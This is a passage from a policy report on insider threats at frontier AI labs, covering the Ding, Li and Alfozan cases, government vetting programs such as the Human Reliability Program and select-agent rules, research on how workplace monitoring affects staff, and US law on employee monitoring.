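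| Li, xAI | 17 days | A routine review of security logs | Very unlikely | xAI's allegations in a civil lawsuit |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | About 2 days for the recorder; longer if he made earlier recordings | Staff found the recorder | Only if it had uncovered his alleged contacts with Saudi officials | Not guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 |

Activity monitoring clearly led to the discovery only in Li's case, and by then he had left. In Alfozan's case, logs and camera footage became useful once staff had the recorder and knew what they were trying to explain. Without these records, OpenAI might have had no suspect, but they only helped staff reconstruct the alleged act after it happened.

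The delays also measure different things, so an average of the three would be meaningless. Ding's 19 months are counted from the first of many uploads, and Li's 17 days from a single day of alleged copying. Alfozan's two days are how long a physical object was in a room, where anyone might have come across it.

### Could vetting have helped?

Continuous vetting that checks for arrests and debts would probably have done little in these cases. None of the accounts mentions an earlier arrest or money trouble. xAI says it runs background checks on employees who may access its data. Li had just received millions of dollars, so a credit check would have made him look safer.

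Ding is the most likely exception. The US government's system also checks foreign travel, and his five months in China could have prompted someone to ask what he was doing there. However, many Chinese employees of American companies make long visits home, mostly to see their families. A search of Chinese business records might have revealed more if it had found his company, but US databases would not necessarily include it. Even if Google had received a prompt report of his job offer, the copying would already have begun, because the indictment dates his first upload 23 days before the emails about the offer.

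The relevant information about Alfozan was in private messages. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and with officials at a Saudi ministry, and discussed the kingdom's AI plans. Arrest and credit databases would not contain those conversations, and a rule requiring staff to report contacts with foreign officials would have revealed them only if he had obeyed it. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors also allege that his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, but they travelled in October, after staff had found the recorder.

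### The insiders nobody has found

These cases can't show how often labs catch insiders, because they include only people whom an employer discovered and whose cases became public. A company that finds a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, especially if a lawsuit would reveal what was stolen or how weak its security was. The cases here exclude leaks to the press, which raise different questions.

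The sample is also biased towards insiders who leave physical or digital traces. Ding and Li allegedly copied files, and Alfozan allegedly hid a device. When someone takes only ideas, the lab might see only a competitor making the same advance, which often happens without theft.

Known cases make discovery look faster than it is, because the slowest cases have not been discovered yet. If someone began stealing files in January 2026 and went unnoticed for as long as Ding did, the lab would not find out until August 2027. The cases known by the end of 2026 therefore include thefts from that year that were discovered quickly, but none that take as long as Ding's to discover.

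All three men are foreign nationals, but three cases are too few to justify watching foreign staff more closely. Thefts that might benefit another country are also more likely to become known, because prosecutors and journalists give them particular attention. The accounts include no comparison with the men's honest foreign colleagues or with American employees who took files to a competitor. Li's new employer was an American company, and the judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

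Labs have better data than the public because they also know about the cases they handled privately. For each confirmed case, a lab could record when the act took place, when a system first logged it and when a person first examined that log. In Li's case, a system probably logged the act the same day, and a person first examined the log 17 days later. This suggests that xAI needed faster review more than it needed more data.

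## Could AI lab staff be vetted as nuclear and biological workers are?

The law limits each US government vetting program to people with a particular kind of access, whether to classified information, to nuclear plants and weapons, or to dangerous pathogens, so an AI lab cannot enrol its staff just because their work is sensitive. Congress could create a similar program for the people who build frontier models (the most capable AI models). Experience in nuclear and biological work supports close vetting for the few dozen people who can access a model's weights, but not for a whole research staff.

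### The legal routes

A company can get security clearances for its staff only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors it for work that requires classified information. The government then reviews the company, including any foreign ownership. After that, the company can request clearances for employees who need the information, but it may not build up a reserve of cleared people. A lab with a defense contract could therefore get clearances for the engineers who work on it, but not for the colleagues who train its commercial models.

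The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear power companies to fingerprint anyone who will enter a plant unescorted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) passes the prints to the FBI for a criminal record check. Most other private employers must rely on commercial checks and court records, because they can get an FBI fingerprint check only if a federal or state law authorises it for that kind of job.

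The third route covers "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous. Anyone who needs unescorted access to them must pass a security risk assessment. According to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), applicants at the time gave their fingerprints and answered questions about crimes, drug use and mental health, and officials searched federal databases. The FBI received automatic notice if the police arrested and fingerprinted an approved person, and it had begun rechecking names about every six months. Pathogen researchers therefore underwent a basic form of continuous vetting years before most people with security clearances did.

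The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program adds further checks for people who work with nuclear weapons and the material for them.

| Program | What it examines | Can foreign nationals qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security clearance | Crime, terrorist ties, money, drugs and alcohol, psychological conditions, foreign influence, past security violations | Normally not |
| Nuclear plant access | Identity, work history, credit, criminal record, psychological fitness | Yes |
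| Select agents | Crime, terrorist ties, drug use, commitment to a mental institution, immigration status | Yes, but not citizens of states that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents |
| Human Reliability Program | Everything in a clearance, plus yearly medical, psychological and supervisory reviews | Normally not, since it requires a clearance |

### The Human Reliability Program, step by step

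The Department of Energy's rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004, since revised), cover people who work on nuclear explosives, who can reach large quantities of weapons-usable material, or who know the weaknesses in how the government protects it in transit. Before adding another position to the program, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary. If so, the site must adopt those controls where practicable. An AI lab should adopt the same rule, because removing an engineer's ability to copy the model weights is more reliable than predicting whether they will.

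Suppose Martin Hale, the fictional researcher with the debts and the drunk-driving arrest, worked on nuclear explosives instead of AI training code. Before he started, he would need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's clearance for material up to Top Secret. He would sign releases that let officials collect and share information about him, and take drug and alcohol tests. A doctor would examine him, and a psychologist would give him a written test and an interview. He would be disqualified if he had used a hallucinogen in the past five years. Some positions would also require a counterintelligence evaluation, possibly with a polygraph.

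He would then have to requalify at least every 12 months. His supervisor would review his reliability from personal knowledge. The doctor would examine him again, using a description of his tasks to judge which conditions matter, and the psychologist would interview him every year and repeat the written test every third year. He would also face random drug and alcohol tests, with two hours to appear for each. A program official would weigh all these results. Finally, a security specialist would review his file. Even if the specialist resolved a concern in his favor and he kept his clearance, the program could still turn him down.

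Between reviews, Hale would have to report any physical or mental condition that needed medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, he would have to see the program's medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. He would also have to report colleagues whose behavior raised doubts about their reliability. The Department of Energy staff guide *What Is the HRP?* says employees should report out-of-character behavior if stress or serious personal problems could explain it.

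Hale's arrest could lead to his temporary removal. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must stop that person's sensitive work at once and bar them, even under escort, from the areas that hold the material. The supervisor has 24 hours to notify the program official, who has five business days to notify Hale in writing. The removal is a precaution and does not count as a finding that he is unfit. It is not in itself a reason to cut his pay.

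The program official can then reinstate Hale or refer the case to senior officials, who can reinstate him, order an assessment or treatment, or revoke his certification. If they revoke it, he has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing he must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking him back. The judge ignores any evidence that he has reformed since the decision and must resolve doubts against him.

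The most useful part of the program for an AI lab to adopt would be temporary removal on full pay. A manager who can pause someone's access without accusing them has less reason to ignore a worrying sign. The medical rules would be harder to defend at a lab. A researcher who expects to lose access after disclosing depression may avoid treatment, and a lab has far less reason than a weapons site to fear that an ill employee could cause a fatal accident.

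The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule in May that would make the program's regulation expire after five years unless the department extends it. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it. The department gave many other regulations in the same rule only one year, but allowed five for this one because it considered the program important for protecting its staff, sites and materials.

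### Nuclear plants and the limits of background checks

Nuclear power plants rely less on medical reviews and more on reports from colleagues. NRC rules have long required plant operators to investigate a worker's background, arrange a psychological assessment, and train staff to notice and report worrying behavior. Workers must also report their own arrests. The operator decides who gets access, but may not deny it solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or dropped charges. An AI lab could adopt that protection without a new law.

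Observation fails if people do not report what they see. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Sharif Mobley, who had unescorted access to five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, though not to their most critical areas. An NRC report found that he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some members of his union to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of those union members did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. The guide does not describe any attempt by Mobley to harm a plant, so the case is evidence only of a failure to report.

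Bunn and Sagan collected security failures at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and bodyguard units to identify assumptions that had proved wrong. One such assumption was that background checks solve the insider problem. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He had not yet planned the theft when he was hired, so a check at that point could not have detected it.

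In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Even perfect vetting would not have prevented the robbery. An AI lab that requires two people to approve a transfer of weights has the same weakness, and a delay on large transfers might help more than more vetting of either person.

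Officials can also have the right information and fail to use it. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, yet his official evaluations were all positive. The Army kept detailed records only at each post and destroyed them when he moved on. Removing him would have been slow and cumbersome, some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look discriminatory, and his superiors knew he would soon be someone else's responsibility. AI labs could easily make the same mistake, because a manager who has doubts about a researcher may be relieved when a competitor hires them.

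These cases disprove the claim that screening is enough, but they cannot show how often it fails. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, and nobody can count the people whom screening turned away before they did harm. Bunn and Sagan advise continuing to screen staff but building the other defenses as if screening had missed someone. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) also points out that people accused or convicted in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening.

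Careful vetting does not ensure careful work either. The Human Reliability Program covers people who guard weapons-grade material, yet in 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking.

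### Bruce Ivins and the 2009 advice on biologists

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, infecting at least 22 people and killing five. In 2008 the Justice Department announced that it had intended to seek an indictment against Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army research institute. He had already taken his own life, so no court has tested the case against him. Bunn and Sagan think that the best available evidence points to Ivins and that his main motive was probably to revive interest in the threat of anthrax rather than to kill. He had no sympathy for the terrorists the letters imitated, so a search for disloyalty or foreign ties would probably have found nothing.

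The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity how to make people with access to select agents more reliable. One option was a mandatory national program like those for nuclear weapons, with psychological tests, medical reviews and clearances. The board concluded in May 2009 that such a program was "unnecessary at this time". It recommended improving the existing security risk assessment instead, and leaving institutions free to set up stricter programs.

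The board's main reason was the lack of evidence that the extra checks could identify insider threats. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify someone who intends harm. It dismissed credit checks as "essentially meaningless" for a group that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Heavy debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might make someone vulnerable to coercion, but there was no objective way to measure reliability from such facts.

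The board also expected the program to do harm. It predicted that some talented young scientists, who have other options, would move to fields with fewer rules. Universities might give up the research, or it might move abroad, leaving the country with fewer vaccines and treatments. The board also suggested that cutting these researchers off from other scientists could increase the insider threat. These were predictions, and the board gave no count of scientists who had left a workplace that already had such a program.

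It also argued that pathogens are unlike nuclear material. Most occur in nature, and a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so an inventory cannot show that nothing has been stolen. Model weights fall between the two. A thief can copy them without removing the original, as with a pathogen, but they do not occur in nature and a lab can keep them in a few guarded places, as with plutonium. The case for nuclear-style vetting is therefore stronger for people who handle weights than for people who work on research ideas, which spread easily.

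Fewer than 1 percent of applicants fell into a category that barred them from access. The board took this as a sign that institutions were already screening people effectively, but the argument was weak because those categories cover people such as convicted criminals and fugitives, who are rare among scientists anyway. The figure doesn't measure how many of the approved researchers might steal a pathogen.

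The board also had not heard from investigators about how the Army vetted Ivins. A court-authorised panel that later read his psychiatric records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The panel's conclusion is the best argument for medical review, but it is based on one case, and the panel's members knew what he was accused of. The board's doubts about predicting behavior from such records also apply to this conclusion.

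Many of the people the board consulted thought engaged local leaders were the best protection. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* lists the same theme, along with a general lack of support for a two-person rule. The board wanted laboratory heads to know their staff well enough to notice a change. It also wanted staff not to see reporting as "snitching", since the change will usually be caused by a temporary problem such as a bereavement or divorce. Following this advice takes few resources, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for the tests the board rejected.

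Since 2012, as a compromise, the government's rules have required institutions to assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous select agents, known as "Tier 1" agents, and to keep assessing them afterwards. Each institution designs and runs its own assessments, so there is still no single national program.

### Proposals for AI labs

RAND's proposed reliability program for staff with direct access to the weights would leave the lab in charge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' strictest security level would require a national clearance for the most sensitive research. Congress could also choose something in between, modelled on the select-agent law. It could list a few positions, such as those whose holders can copy weights or change a training run without approval, and have the FBI check the people in them.

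The best argument for involving the government is that it has information no lab can buy. The select-agent law bars anyone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. A lab would not learn of such a suspicion by searching court records and credit files. In the OpenAI recorder case, the only record check that might have revealed Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged contacts with Saudi officials is a check of intelligence files, though nothing public suggests that any agency knew of them.

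A shared program could also stop labs from unknowingly hiring people whom other labs dismissed for misconduct. Certification under the Human Reliability Program moves with a person from one site to another, and the new site must confirm it before that person starts sensitive work. AI labs have no equivalent, so a researcher whom one lab quietly dismissed for copying files could start at another the next month. A shared record would need a fair way to challenge mistakes, since a false entry could end someone's career in the industry.

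Opponents can point out that the evidence has hardly improved since 2009. Researchers have still not shown that debts, grievances or personality tests predict which staff will become insider threats. Clearance decisions also take months already, which is too long for a lab hiring someone for a six-month project. Adding thousands of AI researchers to the queue would slow the vetting of people who handle classified material.

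Government vetting would also give officials power over who may do AI research. Someone who loses a clearance can usually find work that does not need one, but a researcher barred from every frontier lab might have to leave the field. Officials could misuse that power against people who criticise their policies, particularly if the standard were as vague as "reliability". A narrow list of disqualifying facts, like the one used for access to select agents, would leave less room for abuse than a general judgment of character.

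Most of these objections are weaker when fewer people are vetted. RAND's limit of 50 people working directly with the weights would be under 2 percent of a lab with 3,000 staff, few enough for the lab to pay for careful investigations and offer other work to anyone who declines. The case for vetting everyone else is much weaker, because the lab would be asking thousands of people to accept close scrutiny to protect ideas that a vetted employee could still remember and take elsewhere.

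A lab should also vet the people who run the vetting. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

### Foreign nationals

The choice between nuclear-style clearances and the select-agent rules used for biologists would determine how many foreign researchers could stay on a lab's most important work. Clearances normally require US citizenship, so requiring them would remove many staff from that work, however loyal they were. The select-agent rules would exclude far fewer, because their nationality restriction covers only people from countries the US lists as state sponsors of terrorism, and it exempts permanent residents. China has never been on that list, so a Chinese biologist can qualify, while an Iranian student without permanent residence cannot.

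Supporters of a citizenship rule argue that foreign governments can put pressure on employees' relatives back home, and that US databases hold little about someone's life abroad. Both points are true, but citizenship is a crude measure of either problem, since a naturalised American may have parents in the same city as a colleague who is still waiting for citizenship. The rule also would not have excluded Ivins or Hanssen, who were both born in America.

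A lab that excluded every Chinese researcher would lose a large part of its talent to competitors, possibly including Chinese ones. Bunn and Sagan do describe a case that seems to support excluding a whole group. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, and two of them killed her that October. Moving them might have saved her life, but the officials were responding to a specific and immediate threat to one person, and the case doesn't show how many loyal guards a general ban would remove.

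The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted the United States to keep welcoming foreign scientists but to screen them as rigorously as Americans. It admitted that information about people born abroad can be hard to gather, and recommended periodically checking approved researchers against immigration records. Those checks would reveal an expired visa but not a threat against someone's family. A lab may learn more by letting staff report such pressure confidentially and promising that they will not lose their jobs for asking for help. Any rule based on nationality would also have to comply with discrimination law.

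### What the government requires now

These programs cover AI lab employees only if they also do classified, nuclear or select-agent work. A researcher who trains a commercial frontier model can have full access to its weights without any government check.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not appear to change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA agreed to four layers of control over their models. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The reported terms do not mention vetting staff. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

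The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they acknowledged that the accord's measures may eventually become law. They could use those meetings to agree on which positions need vetting and how thorough it should be. A lab that is alone in introducing strict vetting may lose recruits to less strict competitors, but that risk would be much smaller if all the leading labs adopted the same rules.

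## How does monitoring affect researchers' conduct, morale and recruitment?

On average, electronic monitoring slightly raises employees' stress and slightly lowers their job satisfaction. Its effect on conduct varies more. Programs that confronted people with specific violations have reduced theft and snooping, while general surveillance seems to make some people more likely to cheat. Most of this evidence comes from call centres, restaurants and similar workplaces, and the evidence on scientists mainly concerns criminal investigations.

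### Stress, satisfaction and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies covering 70 separate samples. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Rule-breaking includes loafing online and working slowly as well as more serious misconduct.

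| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff. With a correlation of 0.09, 54.5 percent of the monitored staff and 45.5 percent of the others would be in the half of all staff that breaks more rules.

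The correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking also varies widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of workplaces. These studies don't establish that monitoring causes rule-breaking. Only one of them took place in a laboratory, and some employers may have installed monitoring because their staff were already breaking rules.

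Much of this research is about monitoring productivity, so it is a limited guide to security monitoring at an AI lab. The link between monitoring and lower job satisfaction was stronger where staff had performance targets (−0.25) than where they had none (−0.08). The link with stress was 0.27 where the system gave staff feedback and about zero where it did not. A system for detecting the theft of model weights sets no targets and rarely gives staff feedback, so it may cause less stress than software that times call-centre workers' breaks.

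That advantage disappears if managers start using security logs to judge how hard people work. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them. A lab therefore has a practical as well as an ethical reason to keep security data out of performance reviews.

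The laboratory experiments may understate the stress associated with monitoring. They found no link between the two, whereas field studies found a correlation of 0.16. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is a poor guide to how people respond to years in a job where software records every file they open.

### Why monitored people might break more rules

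*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 US employees, in which those whose employers monitored them were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. To test whether monitoring was the cause, the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the other half.

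Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a lost sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. At an AI lab, a researcher who would once have asked whether they should copy a file might start to assume that copying it is fine if the software allows it.

The experiment is better evidence than the survey because the experimenters decided who would be monitored. But cheating on a task for strangers carries little risk, whereas stealing model weights can lead to prison. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter people who expect immediate punishment, such as shop workers who know they will be fired if a camera catches them stealing. Their results also overlap with the meta-analysis, whose studies of rule-breaking include a paper by Thiel's team.

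Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, found that gig workers misbehaved less after the employer told them about its ethics code or its social and environmental commitments, but that telling them they were being monitored largely cancelled this benefit. Many people join AI labs partly because they believe in the company's mission, and a lab that relies on that commitment could weaken it by announcing that it monitors everyone.

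### When monitoring reduced theft and snooping

The best evidence that monitoring deters theft comes from restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software to catch waiters stealing, for example by cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The software sent managers a weekly report that named the waiter and included only cases too blatant to explain away. When each restaurant got the software depended on the installers' schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with others still waiting.

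Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant, and the weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Existing staff changed their behavior, and managers seem to have fired few of them. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, far more than the recorded theft could explain. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters worked harder for tips to replace the lost income, or that the software also stopped theft it could not identify.

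A hospital trial is closer to security monitoring at a lab. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had noticed the access and considered it a privacy violation, and sent nothing to the other 225. Over the seven-month trial, 2 percent of the warned employees opened records improperly again, compared with 40 percent of the rest.

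This is a very large effect for one email. The monitoring system recorded both groups, so the difference came from telling people what the system had detected. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized, although its methods section says the hospital chose the warned employees at random. One of its three authors works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

An AI lab could send a similar message when someone opens another team's restricted files. The message would probably stop Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, if he was only curious. But if he was collecting material for the investor, he would learn from the message which activity the lab could see, and he might photograph his screen instead. In the hospital, 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as before, which looks more like curiosity about a relative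 or colleague than systematic theft. A lab should therefore use quick warnings for minor violations and investigate quietly when it suspects someone is taking weights.

Neither study tested monitoring against a spy or an employee acting under threat. An employee under threat cannot stop as easily as a waiter who steals a few dollars.

### Supportive management

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have argued that employers can also reduce insider risk by treating staff well. The university's Software Engineering Institute (2016) asked insider-threat specialists at 23 organisations how supportive their colleagues thought the employer was, and how often employees used computers to commit theft or sabotage. Specialists who reported more support tended to report less of this misconduct.

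This is weak evidence, because one person at each organisation estimated both things. A specialist who regularly deals with misconduct may assume that staff are unhappy. All three insiders the institute also examined saw their employer as unsupportive, but this was to be expected because the institute had chosen cases in which disgruntled employees did harm.

*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* builds on this work. It argues that strict controls can create the resentment that leads some employees to steal or sabotage, and recommends combining them with fair pay, flexible work, help with personal problems and better-trained supervisors. It reports that many insider-risk specialists share this concern and worry that relying too heavily on controls will reduce trust and drive away valued staff. It considers the evidence strong enough for employers to act on now. That seems right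 for measures that would benefit staff anyway, but nobody has shown how many thefts these measures prevent, and having happy staff does not justify loosening a lab's controls on model weights.

### What a false accusation costs

Investigators who misunderstand research can wrongly accuse scientists. In May 2015, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and prosecutors accused him of sharing the design of a restricted American device, called a pocket heater, with colleagues in China. Prosecutors dropped the case that September after other physicists explained that the designs he had sent were for a different device, something an expert could have told investigators before the arrest.

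The Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related offences, in November 2018. In January 2021 it charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China when he applied for a government grant. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after learning that the Department of Energy had not required him to disclose those ties. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022.

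Both men kept their university posts, but many of their colleagues were frightened. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and about 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong fears may have been more likely to respond, and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic probably contributed to the fear. Even so, the survey suggests that a few prosecutions can change how thousands of innocent people work.

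An employer's investigation can harm people who have done nothing wrong, even though it is less frightening than an arrest. By the earlier calculation, a system that scores 3,000 staff every day could flag hundreds of honest people a year. If those people are disproportionately Chinese, their colleagues will notice, and some may leave the lab or stop collaborating with researchers abroad.

Xi's case suggests that a lab should ask a researcher who knows the field and does not work with the suspect to examine the material before anyone makes an accusation. Chen's case suggests that the lab should also check whether the rule the employee supposedly broke exists. Both checks take a few hours.

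### How staff at AI companies have reacted

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told the workers who help train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time and computer use. Workers without a company computer were told to install it on their personal computers, and some objected. xAI then let those who had requested a company computer wait for it to arrive before installing Hubstaff.

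Meta faced a larger protest after it announced in April 2026 that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. More than 1,500 people signed a worker petition against it, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). By June the company was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption.

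Neither company presented these tools as a defense against insiders, so the protests don't show that researchers would object to security monitoring. They do suggest that promising to use data only for a stated purpose doesn't always prevent objections, since Meta had made that promise to staff. Meta's concession would also work poorly in a security system, because a thief could copy files during the pause.

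The earlier complaints at OpenAI about open access to sensitive material show that some staff want more security. Researchers whose unpublished work is at risk may welcome controls on access to it, even if they would resent software that reads their messages.

The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites research by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people were less likely to accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring, and thought the company less ethical. The usual justifications for monitoring did not change their ethical judgment. But AI labs pay far more than most employers and few companies can offer similar work, so candidates may accept more monitoring. No published figures appear to show how many researchers have refused or left a job at an AI lab because of monitoring.

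### Which features have evidence behind them?

Promptly telling employees about a specific violation is the best-supported approach, based on the hospital trial, at least for those who are merely curious. The restaurant software was also specific, reporting only clear cases. Both results favour narrow rules over a general score, which may leave employees not knowing what they did wrong.

Experimental evidence also supports treating monitored staff fairly. Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the money they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt they had been treated fairly. For a lab, this means that the way an investigator treats staff matters as well as the policy.

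The evidence for being open about monitoring and limiting its scope is more about workers' attitudes than their conduct. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored more transparently and less invasively. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 percent. However, Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between studies in which workers were told the purpose of the monitoring and studies in which they were not. A lab should tell staff what it records and why, but it should not expect an explanation to make them like intrusive monitoring.

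A right of appeal has the least direct evidence. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* recommends confidential grievance procedures and investigators who look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, but it reports no test of whether these measures reduce insider incidents. The better argument for an appeal is that alerts are often wrong, and the person who opened a flagged file usually knows best why they did.

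A lab could produce much better evidence by introducing monitoring one team at a time in random order, as the restaurants nearly did by accident. It could then compare stress, resignations and rule-breaking between teams that already have the system and teams still waiting for it. An outside researcher should survey the staff and keep individual answers from the lab, because staff are unlikely to tell the people monitoring them how they feel about it.

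## What does US law allow?

US law lets an AI lab monitor nearly everything staff do on its own systems if it tells them first. It has much less freedom to keep checking their criminal records, give them lie-detector tests or single them out by nationality. A lab can therefore copy the government's activity monitoring fairly closely, but not its continuous vetting. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has some of the strictest rules.

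No single statute governs privacy at work. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) explains that courts apply general principles developed for older technologies, and that federal statutes impose only limited constraints.

### Messages and activity on company systems

The main federal limit is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which makes intercepting other people's messages and calls a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) allows interception if one party consented beforehand, unless the purpose is criminal or wrongful. An employee who signs a clear monitoring policy normally gives that consent.

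Two other exceptions help employers. A company that provides a communication service may intercept messages when necessary to protect its rights or property, which suits a lab that runs its own email. The U.S. Code also exempts certain equipment used in the ordinary course of business. Courts developed this exception in telephone cases and have expected employers to stop listening once a call turned out to be personal. Signed consent is the safest basis for a lab because it doesn't depend on how a court classifies a modern chat service.

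Stored messages fall under a separate part of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* bans unauthorised access to them but exempts access that the service's provider authorises. A lab can therefore search old email on its own servers. If another company hosts the lab's chat, the contract should give the lab's administrators the power to search those messages.

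These legal rules protect communications, so they hardly affect a log of who copied a file of model weights. The narrow monitoring rules described earlier are among the easiest kinds to justify.

Employees have little protection from monitoring once their employer has warned them about it. In *Holmes v. Petrovich*, a California woman emailed her lawyer from her work account after her employer had said that emails sent from it were not private. The appeal court held that she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those messages, according to Proskauer's *Holmes v. Petrovich Dev. Co., 191 Cal. App. 4th 1047 (2011)* (2011).

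California gives conversations more protection. *Penal Code section 632*, as published by Public.Law, makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. A lab that wants to record video meetings and search the transcripts therefore needs consent from outside guests as well as staff. California's wiretapping law also requires every party's consent to read a message in transit, and outsiders who email the lab have not signed its policy. Searching messages after delivery carries less risk. SB 690, a 2026 bill to limit lawsuits over online tracking, would leave both laws intact, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*.

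California's constitution also includes a right to privacy, which courts apply to private employers. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a home for abused children had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The state's supreme court agreed that the camera intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked in the office, but ruled for the employer because it had a good reason for the surveillance and kept it limited. A lab that secretly recorded every researcher's screen for years would be harder to defend.

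New York requires notice even when monitoring is otherwise lawful. Employers who monitor email, calls or internet use must tell new staff in writing, get an acknowledgment and post the notice where staff can see it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*. Fines start at $500 and reach $3,000 for a third offence. The law exempts processes that manage the volume or type of traffic solely to maintain or protect the computer system, as long as they don't target an individual. Connecticut and Delaware also require written notice, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law*.

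### Personal accounts and devices

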